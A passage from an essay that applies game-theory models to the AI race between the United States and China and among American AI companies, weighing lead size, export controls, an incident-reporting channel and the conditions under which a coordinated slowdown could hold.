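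The leads are probably longer too. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If every American company accepted a six-week delay, the country would lose about 12% to 23% of a lead that long.

mtslive, in *America First*, uses a similar argument to ask whether the United States could pace AI progress without an agreement with China. It could do so safely for as long as its lead lasted, provided that Chinese developers didn't speed up and that the Americans had judged the lead correctly. An agreement among companies would thus need no Chinese participation at first, and would need it later if the slowdown went on long enough to exhaust the lead.

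Amodei wants to preserve that lead through export controls on advanced chips while the two governments seek an agreement on safety. In an assurance game, a larger lead would reduce the harm to the United States if it held back and China did not, so the United States could hold back with less confidence that China would do the same. A larger lead could also make restraint less attractive to China, which would be agreeing to stay behind. Public evidence does not show which effect would be stronger.

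After a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but neither would learn from it how fast the other was developing AI. As in Baliga and Sjöström's model, talk without enforcement can help only if neither side has much to gain by racing alone.

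The two races also reinforce each other. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives promoted the idea of a contest with China. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen made the danger of a Chinese victory a central argument in an essay against AI safety regulation.

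A government that accepts this argument is less likely to restrain its companies, even though a law could solve their coordination problem without requiring them to trust one another. The companies then race harder, and the other government has more reason to think its rival won't hold back. Conversely, if American companies slowed down under supervision that outsiders could check, China would have better evidence of American restraint than anything the two governments have said.

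### Whether the race is in the middle range

In most of the models with several equilibria, a safer and a riskier one coexist only when the incentive to take the risk is in an intermediate range. Whether the AI race is in that range depends largely on three quantities that nobody has measured.

Enmity should be low enough that a player would rather accept an even chance of losing than add to the danger. Enmity this low seems plausible between companies whose leaders have similar hopes for AI, and less plausible between governments that see each other's political systems as a threat. But executives may also care about wealth, fame or personal rivalries, and they have little reason to say how much.

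For rivals to sustain a safer equilibrium, decisiveness should be low enough that a player who breaks away gains only a modest advantage. In an ordinary market, a company that falls behind can catch up with its next model. If AI systems begin to build their own successors, an early lead could grow until no rival could catch up. Anthropic's waiting period is meant to slow that process. Besides giving researchers more time, it could make a safer equilibrium easier to sustain if every company adopted it.

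Companies will keep to the safer option only if the danger of the riskier one outweighs the gain from breaking away. The 10% figures from Amodei and Musk are personal judgements about AI as a whole, but a company's choice depends on how much of the danger would disappear if everyone slowed down. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce it, which would favour a safer equilibrium, but he offers no estimate. A company that thought the same delay would remove only one percentage point of risk might race even if it were certain that all the others would wait.
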